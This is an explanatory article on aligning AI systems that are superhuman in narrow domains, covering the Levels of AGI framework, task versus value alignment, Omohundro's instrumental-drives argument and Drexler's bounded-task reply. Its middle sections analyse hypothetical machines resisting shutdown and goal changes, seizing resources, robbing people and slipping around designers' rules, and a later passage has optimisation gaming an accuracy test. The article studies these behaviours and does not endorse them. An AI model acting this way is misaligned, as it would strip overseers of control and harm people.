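# Alignment of AI systems that are superhuman only in specific domains

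## Narrow superhuman systems and what aligning them means

Some AI systems outperform every human at one kind of work but are mediocre or useless at most others. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Much of its theory concerns hypothetical systems that are more capable than people at nearly everything, and researchers disagree about how far that theory applies to systems that are superhuman in only one domain. Such a system may need an objective that reflects human values, or only a well-specified task.

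The phrase "superhuman in one domain" covers very different things. Stockfish is a free chess engine that only picks chess moves. In 2014 it beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, over two games that he began a pawn ahead, and it has improved enormously since. Its developers released version 19 in September 2026 and reported that, against version 18, it wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses. Chess has fixed rules, a winner and a rating list, so "superhuman" has a clear meaning there.

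"Superhuman" has a looser meaning for a recommender system, the software that decides which posts, films or products a person sees first. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found that such systems predicted which jokes someone would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did. But no person ranks a feed for a hundred million users, so there is no human expert to compare the system with at that task. The system's skill is also in predicting people's reactions, which is different from knowing what would be good for them.

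Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, is a general-purpose language model, and finding software flaws is one skill that stands out among its very wide range of abilities. It found flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developer, Anthropic, did not explicitly train it for this.

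Cost also complicates the comparison. The forum post *superhuman isn't well specified* discusses o3, an older OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on a set of puzzles where the average paid online worker gets about 64%. The model beat the average worker but used far more effort. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, while a person can solve one for about $5. Stockfish doesn't need this caveat because it runs on a phone.

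### The Levels of AGI framework

Much of the literature takes its vocabulary from "Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out in *Position* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The framework classifies systems by generality and performance. A system is either narrow, meaning it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels, and above the lowest ones the framework compares systems with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a chess program is measured against chess players rather than the general public.

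| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, toxicity detectors |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
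| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues put it at level 5, the top level, because it does this one task better than the world's leading scientists. AlphaZero learned chess and two other board games by playing against itself. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence.

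Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting is approximate because no standard set of tests exists. For example, their table places AlphaGo one level below superhuman, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists it with AlphaFold as superhuman in a single domain. The two papers differ even though they come from the same company and share two authors. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework, still lists the lack of robust comparisons with human performance as one of the field's gaps.

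The two-way split between narrow and general is also crude. Stockfish plays one game, AlphaZero plays three, and a language model that excels at security work can also write a sonnet. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to the split, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades a system's generality in five steps, by the number and variety of tasks it has mastered.

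A narrow superhuman system is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in one domain but not in most others. This definition is based on the system's pattern of skill, regardless of how it was built, so it includes some models that Morris and colleagues would classify as "general".

Writers disagree about whether to call such a system superintelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat this definition as standard in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Genewein and colleagues use the word similarly and explicitly exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, starts from a broader definition, anything more intelligent than humans, and the phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" also uses the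 word more broadly. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed the term "savant" for systems that are superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere.

Calling AlphaFold a superintelligence applies to it concerns that Bostrom developed for more general machines. He granted that calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess, but held that a further set of profound issues arises only with machines general enough to substitute for humans across the board. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues instead that a system does not have to be general to be dangerous, because superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. Whether we call narrow systems superintelligent does not determine which claim is right.

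### Three ways to be narrow

A purpose-built system is trained from the start for one task and handles only that task's inputs and outputs. Stockfish is one of the purest examples. Its developers trained its neural network on hundreds of billions of chess positions. It accepts only chess input, and version 19 responds to an invalid board position by printing an error message and shutting down.

A specialised general model is a general-purpose model, usually a language model, that developers have trained further or set up for one task, as Microsoft has done in medicine. Although its task is narrow, the model usually keeps its general knowledge.

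Other systems are general models with uneven skills, such as Mythos Preview, discussed above. Genewein and colleagues call such capability profiles "jagged", and judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term "strange intelligence". They argue that we should expect AI to be uneven, because general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and ranking it on a single scale requires arbitrary choices. Skills can also be uneven within a domain, so a system with superhuman insight and superhuman average performance can still make errors there that few people would make.

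These differences affect how long a system stays narrow. Stockfish is narrow by design, and improving it will only make it better at chess. An uneven general model is narrow because there are things it does not yet do well, and the next version may do some of them well.

### What counts as a domain

The word "domain" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to what developers trained a system on, what the system knows about, what it can act on, or what its actions affect. A system's action space is the set of actions it can take.

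For Stockfish, the domains of training, knowledge, action and effect are nearly the same. Developers trained it on chess positions, it holds no information about anything else, it can choose only among legal moves, and a move changes the state of a game.

A recommender system is narrow in its training, knowledge and actions, but broad in its effects. Developers train it on clicks, views and similar signals, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes. It learns only patterns in that behaviour, and it can only rank items on a screen. But the ranking shapes what a great many people read, watch and buy. Morris and colleagues place recommender systems in a category of AI use whose example risks include radicalisation and targeted manipulation.

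Conversely, a system can have broad knowledge but a small action space. A hospital might use a general language model only to sort referral letters into three piles, though the model would still contain a good deal of information about chemistry, law and human weakness.

So "it is safe because it is narrow" is an incomplete argument. Narrow training data does not establish what effects a system can have, and anyone who relies on a small action space has to explain what keeps it small.

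### Tools and agents

Action spaces also differ in how much of the acting a system does by itself. A tool AI answers or recommends and leaves action to people, while an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal.

Morris and colleagues divide this difference into six levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a human does everything. At the second, AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks, such as a grammar checker. At the third, it is a consultant that plays a substantive part when a human invokes it. At the fourth, it is an equal collaborator, such as a chess program that someone trains against. At the fifth, it is an expert that drives the work while humans guide it, such as a protein-folding system in scientific research. At the highest level, it is a fully autonomous agent. Recommender systems are classed as consultants. This seems to understate their autonomy, since a person invokes them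 just by opening an app, and the software then chooses item after item without being asked for each one.

On this account, capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose which level to use, and they can keep a very capable system in a modest role. The 2023 table marked full autonomy as "not yet unlocked", to be expected only with general systems at the exceptional level or above. That part is now out of date, since Carlini and colleagues describe giving a model one short request to find a vulnerability and letting it experiment alone until it produced a report.

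Under some definitions, an AI system can be both a tool and an agent. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who argues against building AGI at all, gives "competent but narrow and controllable agents" as an example of tool AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). For him, guaranteed human control makes a system a tool.

A system's agency can also vary independently of its breadth. Stockfish works as a tool when a player asks it to analyse a finished game. If the same program is connected to an online account, it becomes an agent in a thin sense, choosing forty moves in a row to win, but all its actions are still chess moves.

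### Two meanings of alignment

An objective is the quantity a system is trained or programmed to increase. Often nobody can measure what people want from the system, so developers use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that only partly matches the real aim.

Even Stockfish has a mismatch between its training target and its developers' aim. They want it to win games, but they train its network to reproduce the scores that another engine, Leela, gives to positions. The mismatch does little damage because the developers can easily measure how well Stockfish wins games. Before they accept a change to the program, volunteers' computers play tens of thousands of games between the new version and an older one, and the developers reject the change if it doesn't perform well enough. Recommender systems use clicks as a proxy for what users want or value, but there is no final score to check the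 clicks against.

Alignment can be judged by two standards. Task alignment means that the system does its assigned task as its users intend, within the limits they set. Value alignment is a stricter standard that a task-aligned system can still fail, because it requires the system's objective to reflect what people care about in general, beyond the task.

Researchers use the bare word "alignment" for both. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, collect definitions that range from acting in accordance with human values to following the goals its designers intended. They point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word owes an answer to two questions, what is being aligned and to what. They find three main answers in the literature:

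- *Task reliability* compares a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions.
- *Social judiciousness* holds deployed systems, in their real settings, to some outside moral or social standard.
- *Takeover avoidance* is about what a future general or superintelligent system optimises for, and requires that this not lead it to seize control from people.

A recommender system's designers and critics can agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about whether it is aligned, because they mean different things by the word. The system may maximise clicks exactly as its designers want, but Jha and colleagues note that critics call such systems misaligned with values like truthfulness or social cohesion.

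None of the three concepts matches task alignment or value alignment exactly. Task reliability, as Jha and colleagues define it, counts any shortfall from the most competent possible output as misalignment. This makes "aligned" nearly synonymous with "skilled", so a superhuman system would pass almost automatically. Task alignment also requires the system to respect limits that users set, which a highly capable system can still break. Value alignment combines parts of the other two concepts and is therefore more demanding than either. Like takeover avoidance, it constrains what the system optimises for, and like social judiciousness, it takes its standard from outside the task. A platform could make its recommender socially harmless by adding rules and filters around the ranking software, even if that software still optimised for clicks.

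Jha and colleagues also separate harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. A system that beats every human at its task may still make occasional mistakes, but the remaining concern is mostly misdirected competence. There are four main positions on what to do about it. Some researchers argue that gaining resources and staying switched on help any system that pursues a goal strongly enough, whatever its domain, so the objective itself must reflect human values. Others answer that a system needs only task alignment if its task is bounded and it has no information or actions beyond that task. Advocates of domain-specific superintelligence want developers to build systems that surpass people in fields such as medicine, but not to build general superintelligence. The fourth position is that the main danger lies in what people do with the system. Morris and colleagues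 share this view, writing that the risks of narrow AI likely stem more from human actions.

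## The case that every strong goal-seeker needs human values

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the best-known early argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. In March 2008 he told a conference in Memphis that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous and would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

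The robot's behaviour comes from instrumental subgoals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any goal. It doesn't require malice or a built-in instruction to survive. Omohundro called these subgoals "drives", which he defined in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A designer can therefore build a robot without these drives, but has to do it on purpose.

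### From winning games to guarding the plug

For Omohundro, an intelligent system is anything that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or from hand-written rules. To compare uncertain outcomes, such a system needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the system takes that action:

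EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A rational agent, in the economist's sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Omohundro borrows a theorem from economics, which states that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep spending money to travel in circles. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite its own code would find and remove such flaws, and so come closer and closer to maximising expected utility.

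This is the weakest step. The theorem shows that inconsistent preferences can leave an agent worse off, but it doesn't show that a particular machine will repair them. Stockfish, for example, does not rewrite itself and depends on its developers for changes. Exact calculation is also infeasible in most settings. Omohundro (2011) estimated that it would take roughly N × S^N × A^N computational steps, for N rounds with S possible observations and A possible actions in each. With S = A = 10 and N = 20, that is about 2 × 10^41 steps. He accepted that real systems must fall short of full rationality, but argued that systems built to do a job well within their limits would show the same drives. The chess example requires only a machine that compares plans by their expected number of wins, which doesn't take perfect rationality.

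Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins, and it expects to win 900 of its next 1,000. There is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it before the first game, in which case it wins none. It can ignore this risk or take some precaution, which may use up playing time.

| What the robot does | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| Ignores the risk | 0.9 × 900 = 810 |
| Removes the risk at no cost | 900 |
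| Removes the risk but misses 20 games | 0.9 × 980 = 882 |
| Removes the risk but misses 100 games | 0.9 × 900 = 810 |

Removing the risk is worth 90 wins, so the robot prefers any way of removing it that sacrifices fewer than 90. Asking the owner nicely and locking the owner out differ only in how many wins the robot gives up. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends this reasoning to murder. If the owner keeps returning to the plug, stopping the owner permanently becomes a subgoal, because nothing in the utility function counts against killing.

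The same calculation applies when the owner tries to change the robot's goal. If the owner made it spend half its games on checkers, it would win about 450 games of chess instead of 900, and its present utility function doesn't count wins at checkers. It would therefore lose 450 wins, five times the expected loss from the risk of losing power, so it has a stronger reason to prevent the change. There are exceptions. Omohundro allows that a system might accept new goals to avoid a shutdown, and for this robot 450 wins would be better than none. He also describes agents that would add a desire for revenge to their own goals so that others believe their threats.

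The robot has a similar reason to acquire resources. If extra computing power raised its chance of winning each game from 90% to 95%, it would gain 50 more wins per 1,000 games. Money would help too, since it buys chess books, tutors and processor time, and Omohundro's robot ends up breaking into computers and robbing banks. Copies of the robot guard against the loss of any one machine, and they also play more chess if its utility function counts their wins. With a goal like "win as many games as possible", there is always another game to win, so no amount of energy or hardware is enough. Omohundro extends this reasoning to space exploration.

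### When the incentive disappears

Much of this depends on the goal being open-ended. Suppose instead that only the current game counts. The robot has a 90% chance of winning if it plays on, and a 10% chance of being unplugged first. The other 999 games no longer matter, so the robot loses most of its reason to guard the plug. A goal change that takes effect after the game also would not affect its chance of winning.

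The robot still has a small incentive to avoid being unplugged if an unplugged game counts as a failure to win. Its chance of winning is then 0.81 with the risk of being unplugged and 0.9 without it. The difference is small, but a strict maximiser will act on it if doing so takes little enough effort.

Changing how the goal scores interruptions would remove the robot's remaining incentive to protect itself. Suppose an interrupted game earns a score equal to the robot's chance of winning when the power went out. With a 10% risk of interruption, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9, the same as without the risk, so the robot gains nothing by protecting itself. But if an interruption counted as a draw, worth half a win, a robot in a losing position would do better by getting someone to unplug it.

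These changes make the robot indifferent to being unplugged, but it still has some use for more resources. Extra computing power, for example, raises its chance of winning the current game from 0.90 to 0.95, though the chess clock leaves it little time to acquire more. A designer who wants to prevent all resource-seeking still has to limit both the robot's goal and the resources it can obtain.

### What the argument assumes

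The chess robot guards its plug only if four things are true of it:

1. *Its goal is about the world.* The robot's utility depends on what happens over time, including whether there are any future games.
2. *Its model of the world includes the off switch.* It represents the fact that people can cut the power and that it wins no games afterwards.
3. *Its actions reach the switch.* It can affect the plug, the people near it, or some other machine that could run a copy.
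4. *It plans well enough.* It can find a chain of steps that leads from chess to the plug and work out that the chain is worth the trouble.

Omohundro's 2011 slides contain a similar list. They state as theorems that rational systems resist shutdown, resist changes to their utility functions and seek more resources. The theorems assume, among other things, that utility depends on the environment, that the system's actions are effective and that the mind is external to its environment. The last assumption fits poorly with an argument about shutdown, because a system that can be unplugged is part of its environment.

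Stockfish has only the planning skill, and only for chess. Getting better at chess would not give it any of the other three. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, learns about the internet, money and computer science, so it is a general agent whose only goal is to play chess.

The argument is still relevant to narrow superhuman systems, because none of its four premises requires superhuman ability at everything. If developers set up a language model to play brilliant chess and connected it to a computer's command line, the model could know what a shutdown is and have some means of affecting one, even if it were unremarkable at most other work. Whether it also had a lasting goal of winning would depend on how they trained it and what they asked it to do.

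### Narrow assignments with unlimited means

Two other thought experiments give a system a narrow task and no limits on how to carry it out. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. He speculated that it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof faster. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares recount the idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) as an early example of Omohundro's intuition.

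Few tasks are narrower than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Pure mathematics involves no people, and the work ends when the machine has a proof. But that end point doesn't help much if the machine cannot tell in advance how much searching it will need, since every additional computer improves its chances until it finds the proof. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without destroying the Earth, but Minsky's point concerned a machine with unlimited means.

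Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, supplied the other case. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), he imagines telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. Nothing in this instruction rules out theft, kidnapping people to experiment on, or covering the planet with robotic laboratories at the expense of other life. (Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written at length about advanced AI, disputes that automating medical research calls for a system of this kind.)

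The instruction already has a safety clause, but it protects only the patient who receives the finished treatment, not the people the system might experiment on or anyone else. Soares quotes a general version of the problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and some of those variables may be things people care about. In the cancer case, one such variable is the number of laboratories. More laboratories speed up research, and the objective gives no weight to what they displace.

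Soares agrees that a system this clever might know what its makers meant, but denies that knowing is enough. Even if it could describe their intentions perfectly, it would still have to be designed to act on them. People, for example, understand that evolution made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway.

Omohundro also doesn't think that designers can simply forbid each bad method as they think of it. In his *The Future of Computing* (2012), the chess robot discovers that it can get money by robbing people at cash machines. Its designers make it averse to going within ten feet of one, so it robs people from just outside that distance. When they teach it that stealing money is wrong, it steals something else, and when they teach it not to take things by force, it hires someone to do so. The rules fail because each one blocks only one way of getting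 money, which remains just as useful for chess.

Soares also gives a real example involving a very simple system. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit, which produces a regular repeating signal. The algorithm ended up using the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm did not model the room or plan to use the other computers, so the experiment is no evidence for self-protection or power-seeking. It does show that a system built for one technical task can find a solution its designers never considered, if its physical set-up allows one.

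### A mathematical version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to support Omohundro's reasoning with something more rigorous than stories about robots. Their model divides the universe into regions. In each region an agent can take actions, some of which use up resources while others produce them. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of every region, adds these up, and follows the feasible plan with the highest total. People live in one region, h, and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that it gives every possible state of h the same utility.

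Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to what happens in region h will not leave the people there alone if two conditions hold. First, some way of extracting resources from h must return at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. Second, those resources must allow a better result in the other regions than the agent could achieve without them. The proof compares the best plan that extracts nothing from h with a plan that extracts the resources. The second plan achieves a better result elsewhere, and the agent is indifferent to its effect on h, so the first plan was not the best one available.

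A little concern for people doesn't fix this. If the agent cares about h, but the best and worst states of h differ in utility by at most Δ, it will still take the resources from h whenever using them elsewhere gains more than Δ. For example, if the chess robot scored injuring its owner as equal to 20 lost games, it would still injure the owner to remove a risk equal to 90 lost games. The agent's values have to cover the right things and also have enough weight to exceed what it could gain toward its goal by violating them.

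The same paper describes a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent can burn a bit for energy and spend that energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. If the agent cares only about 1s outside h, and there are enough 0s there to convert, it burns every bit in h or all but one. If it also values 1s inside h, it turns the bits there into 1s or burns them. In both cases, it destroys any other pattern that somebody living in h might have preferred.

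The model also helps assess two objections. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would have no reason to bother us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful resources elsewhere wouldn't be enough to protect us, because the agent can take those and ours too. Whether it does depends on whether exploiting the Earth yields more resources than it uses, and sunlight alone delivers around 10 million joules a day, or nearly three kilowatt-hours, to each square metre of land. Others have argued that intelligent machines would find it useful to cooperate. In the model, machines cooperate with people for as long as trade yields more than taking what people have.

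The theorem has limits as evidence about actual AI systems. The agent in the model is a perfect maximiser, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model cannot show when a program with limited computing power would start to behave this way. The model also places the agent outside the physical universe, as Omohundro's slides did, so it handles resource seizure much better than self-preservation. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about power-seeking in a different model. Finally, the theorem applies only if the agent can take resource-producing actions in the region where people live, so it does not cover a system that can act only on a chessboard.

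### The remedy, and Omohundro's reply to his critics

Omohundro, Soares and Benson-Tilsen all conclude that a harmless-sounding task does not make a system harmless, but they differ somewhat on the remedy. Soares is the most demanding. He argues that a superintelligent system would have to learn in detail what people value, and be motivated by it, to do even simple tasks safely. Omohundro similarly wants designers to give the chess robot compassionate and altruistic values from the start, because it will resist later changes to its goals.

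But Omohundro thinks limits on a system can offer protection too. A system that could run only on one machine, for a set time and with a fixed amount of energy, would probably be safe, he writes, though less powerful and less able to deal creatively with the unexpected. His *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) proposes building such limited systems first and using them to help design freer ones. Related posts from the same day propose mathematical proofs that a system will respect its limits. He warns, however, that a proof describes a model of the machine, and a system with a reason to escape would look for places where the real machine differs from the model. So he wants limits that the system's own goals also favour.

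Benson-Tilsen and Soares also allow for an alternative. They write that, under their model, designers can either give a powerful maximiser the right goals or avoid building powerful autonomous maximisers at all. They ask whether the field should aim for tools with so little autonomy, and so small a domain of action, that dangerous subgoals never become a worry. The defenders of the case for human values thus limit it to systems that pursue goals freely in the world.

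Omohundro grew impatient with people who rejected the basic argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he recalls audience members shouting that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as if they were human, or that his reasoning covered only creatures that had evolved. He thought the logic so simple that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once it is off. He argued that the same reasoning applies to companies, insect hives and bacteria, and fails only for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. He had seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals was extremely hard, though simple proposals tended to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

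This is a good answer to the objection that he is treating machines as human, since the argument doesn't rely on feelings or evolution. But it assumes that the machine has the goal in the first place. His sentence begins "If your goal is to play good chess", and a program can pick excellent moves without having any goal about whether it keeps playing.

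## The case that a bounded task needs only task alignment

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS) research project at Utrecht University, bases its objection to Omohundro on how a chess program works. It argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside the game, so no amount of computing power could lead it to pursue that goal by other means. The post is unsigned, but its author is probably Jan Broersen, whom REINS names as the project's leader.

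Broersen first asks whose goal it is to win when a program plays chess. The program's designers decide its search space, meaning the possibilities it can consider, and how it searches them. He concludes that the designers have the goal of winning and the program has none. But he doesn't put much weight on this, and goes on to talk as if programs had goals, because AI designers find it useful.

His main point is about the search space, which in chess consists of positions connected by legal moves, some of them wins for the program. If each position offers about 30 legal moves, a program that looks three turns ahead has 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines of play to examine. Thirty times as much computing power would let it look one turn further, but would not add "lock out the owner" to the list of moves, because the list contains only what the rules of chess allow.

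Broersen then fully concedes the danger of a program that can search through actions outside the game. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, he writes, they shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. Omohundro's chess robot belongs with the drone, because it learns about money and the internet and can act on what it learns. So Broersen agrees with Omohundro more than he seems to, and much of their disagreement is about what counts as a chess program.

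The argument also assumes that designers know what their search space is. Bird and Layzell's circuit experiment was meant to search through oscillators, but the hardware also picked up radio signals from nearby machines. Stockfish avoids this problem because it searches through positions represented inside a program, which have no physical properties to exploit. Nobody writes down a list of moves for a language model. It can produce any text, and the effects depend on what people and other programs do with it. So Broersen's argument works well for purpose-built systems but has little bearing on general models that have been specialised. It also doesn't justify the much broader claim in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the project that warnings of an AI takeover are groundless.

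### What makes a task bounded

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that even a superintelligent system can do a bounded task without the dangers Omohundro described. A bounded task has limits on its scope, its duration and the resources it can use. Drexler's argument doesn't depend on denying that machines have goals.

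Drexler starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. People often cite the thesis as a warning that a highly intelligent machine might pursue something worthless, but Drexler points out that it also allows such a machine to have a goal as small as translating one sentence.

Bostrom also argued that a wide range of goals would lead to roughly the instrumental subgoals Omohundro described. Drexler replies that this range does not include every goal, and that the reasoning applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Staying switched on next week or acquiring a data centre that takes a year to build would not help it translate that sentence, even if it were more intelligent.

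A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Minsky observed that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, since "best possible" puts no limit on the means. Stockfish's task is better described as "choose a move in this position within ten seconds, on this processor", which limits both the time and the hardware.

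Drexler thinks essentially all practical tasks have such limits or could have them, since people want results without undue cost or delay. He includes managing AI services, such as asking users what they need, choosing a system for the job and monitoring its quality. His claim is convincing for translation, but less so when developers care about effects that take a long time to appear. They could score a recommender system on whether someone clicks the next item, or on whether that person still subscribes a year later. The system would rank the same items on the same screen in both cases, but the second objective extends a year into the future.

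### Optimisation as a constraint

Omohundro expected stronger optimisation to bring out dangerous behaviour. For a bounded task, Drexler expects the opposite, because abilities that don't help with the task use resources, and optimisation removes them. He compares AI systems to vehicles. A race car built to break speed records has no room for a busload of people, and in the same way, a system optimised for translation won't be able to plan a route for a car.

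Suppose developers score a translation system by the percentage of sentences it translates correctly, minus one point for each unit of computing it uses. A route-planning component that uses two units and never improves a translation lowers the score by two points. A component that tracks what family words mean in different cultures also uses two units, but it raises accuracy from 90% to 94%, so it adds two points overall. The better the developers' optimisation methods are, the more reliably those methods will find and remove the route planner. If the score ignored computing use, the route planner would not lower it and might remain.

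Drexler therefore requires the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score to count the costs of resources and side effects. Developers can price computing above its market rate during training to eliminate modelling and planning that the task doesn't need. He writes that components optimised under these conditions will have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

Optimisation also keeps anything that raises the score, however it does so. If another component used two units but gained four points by exploiting a fault in the accuracy test, it would survive just as easily as the one that handles family words. Drexler's argument is a good reason to expect a focused system, but developers still have to measure the task properly, which is much of the work of task alignment.

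His newsletter essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) also argues that people shouldn't assume machines will behave like living things by default, because evolution shaped every intelligence people had met before AI, while different selection pressures shape AI systems. This is a fair reply to the intuition that any intelligent thing must want to survive, but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose argument assumes only that a system has a goal and plans how to reach it.

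Drexler also argues that developers can know a good deal about what a neural network lacks, even though networks are opaque and he thinks it would be unwise to assume that this will change. Information that never enters a system, in training or in use, will be absent from its outputs. A system can infer some things it was never given, but one with information about physics and none about language could not infer a Wikipedia article. A system will also lack skills far from its task, just as a vision system cannot prove theorems.

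Both arguments fit purpose-built systems much better than specialised general models. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett still agreed with many parts of Drexler's report but thought it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. (CAIS stands for Comprehensive AI Services, Drexler's term for a collection of AI services that together could do any task.) The report had led Barnett to imagine a separate model for each task, trained from scratch with as little computing as possible. In that world, extra skills cost money, whereas a company that adapts a language model gets them with the model and may have to pay to remove them.

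### Broad knowledge in a small job

Drexler thought that an AI system can be safe even if it has broad knowledge. His main example is machine translation, which benefits from knowledge of human motives, sport, chemistry and much else. Google trained its system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and performed reasonably close to the best models for single pairs. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar internal patterns, which suggests that the network represented meaning largely independently of language.

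None of this broadened the system's job, which was still to take in text and return text, or string → string in the programming notation Drexler uses. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) extends the example to a superintelligent translator that handles multilingual puns with ease but still wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to get better at translating.

But string → string also describes a chatbot. Drexler cites XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and making conversations as long as possible, as an example of the special risks of human-like skills. A translator succeeds when its output matches the meaning of the source text, whereas XiaoIce succeeds when a person keeps talking, so its objective rewards influencing that person. A small action space therefore isn't enough if the objective depends on what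 people do next.

Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for tasks ranging from driving cars to designing city transport systems, but the translation example alone can't establish that.

### Curing cancer in parts

Drexler also answers Soares's cancer example, with its kidnapped test subjects and endless laboratories. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as a single task for one generic system to learn. Even one new diagnostic test draws on many kinds of expertise. Scientists develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems, while managers and reviewers decide which projects to fund. Patients and physicians choose treatments, and regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups oversee the field.

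AI systems could take over the technical and managerial work piece by piece. For example, the work might divide like this:

| Part of the work | What an AI system does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | predicts how a drug will affect a tumour | which drugs to test |
| Experiments | carries out procedures in one laboratory | which procedures to allow |
| Funding | compares the costs and benefits of proposals | which proposals to fund |
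| Treatment | explains the options and their risks | which treatment to use |

In this arrangement, the modelling system can't kidnap anyone because it only returns predictions. The experimental system can act physically, but only in its own laboratory, and new laboratories are built only if people agree to fund them.

Nobody has to write a definition of human welfare into any of these systems. People still make judgements about welfare, for instance when a review board rejects a trial or a patient refuses a treatment because of its side effects. Drexler regards this oversight as part of the task, since law, regulation and institutional rules already require it, and he expects AI to make it more effective. One system could describe a research plan's likely consequences for people, and another could direct scarce human attention to the plans that most need it. In *How (and why) to read Drexler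 on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) identifies a wider theme of Drexler's work here, which is that many of the properties that make AI safe could come from the design of the whole system, with less reliance on the alignment of its parts.

Drexler also argues that developers don't need a formal specification of each task. Google's engineers never wrote down what it means to translate a sentence. The training data, the scoring method and the limits on resources defined the task implicitly, and he expects the same approach to work for much of biomedical research. His argument is more convincing for small tasks, such as reading scans, than for directing research. Google had tens of millions of translated sentences to learn from, but nobody has millions of examples of well-run cancer programmes.

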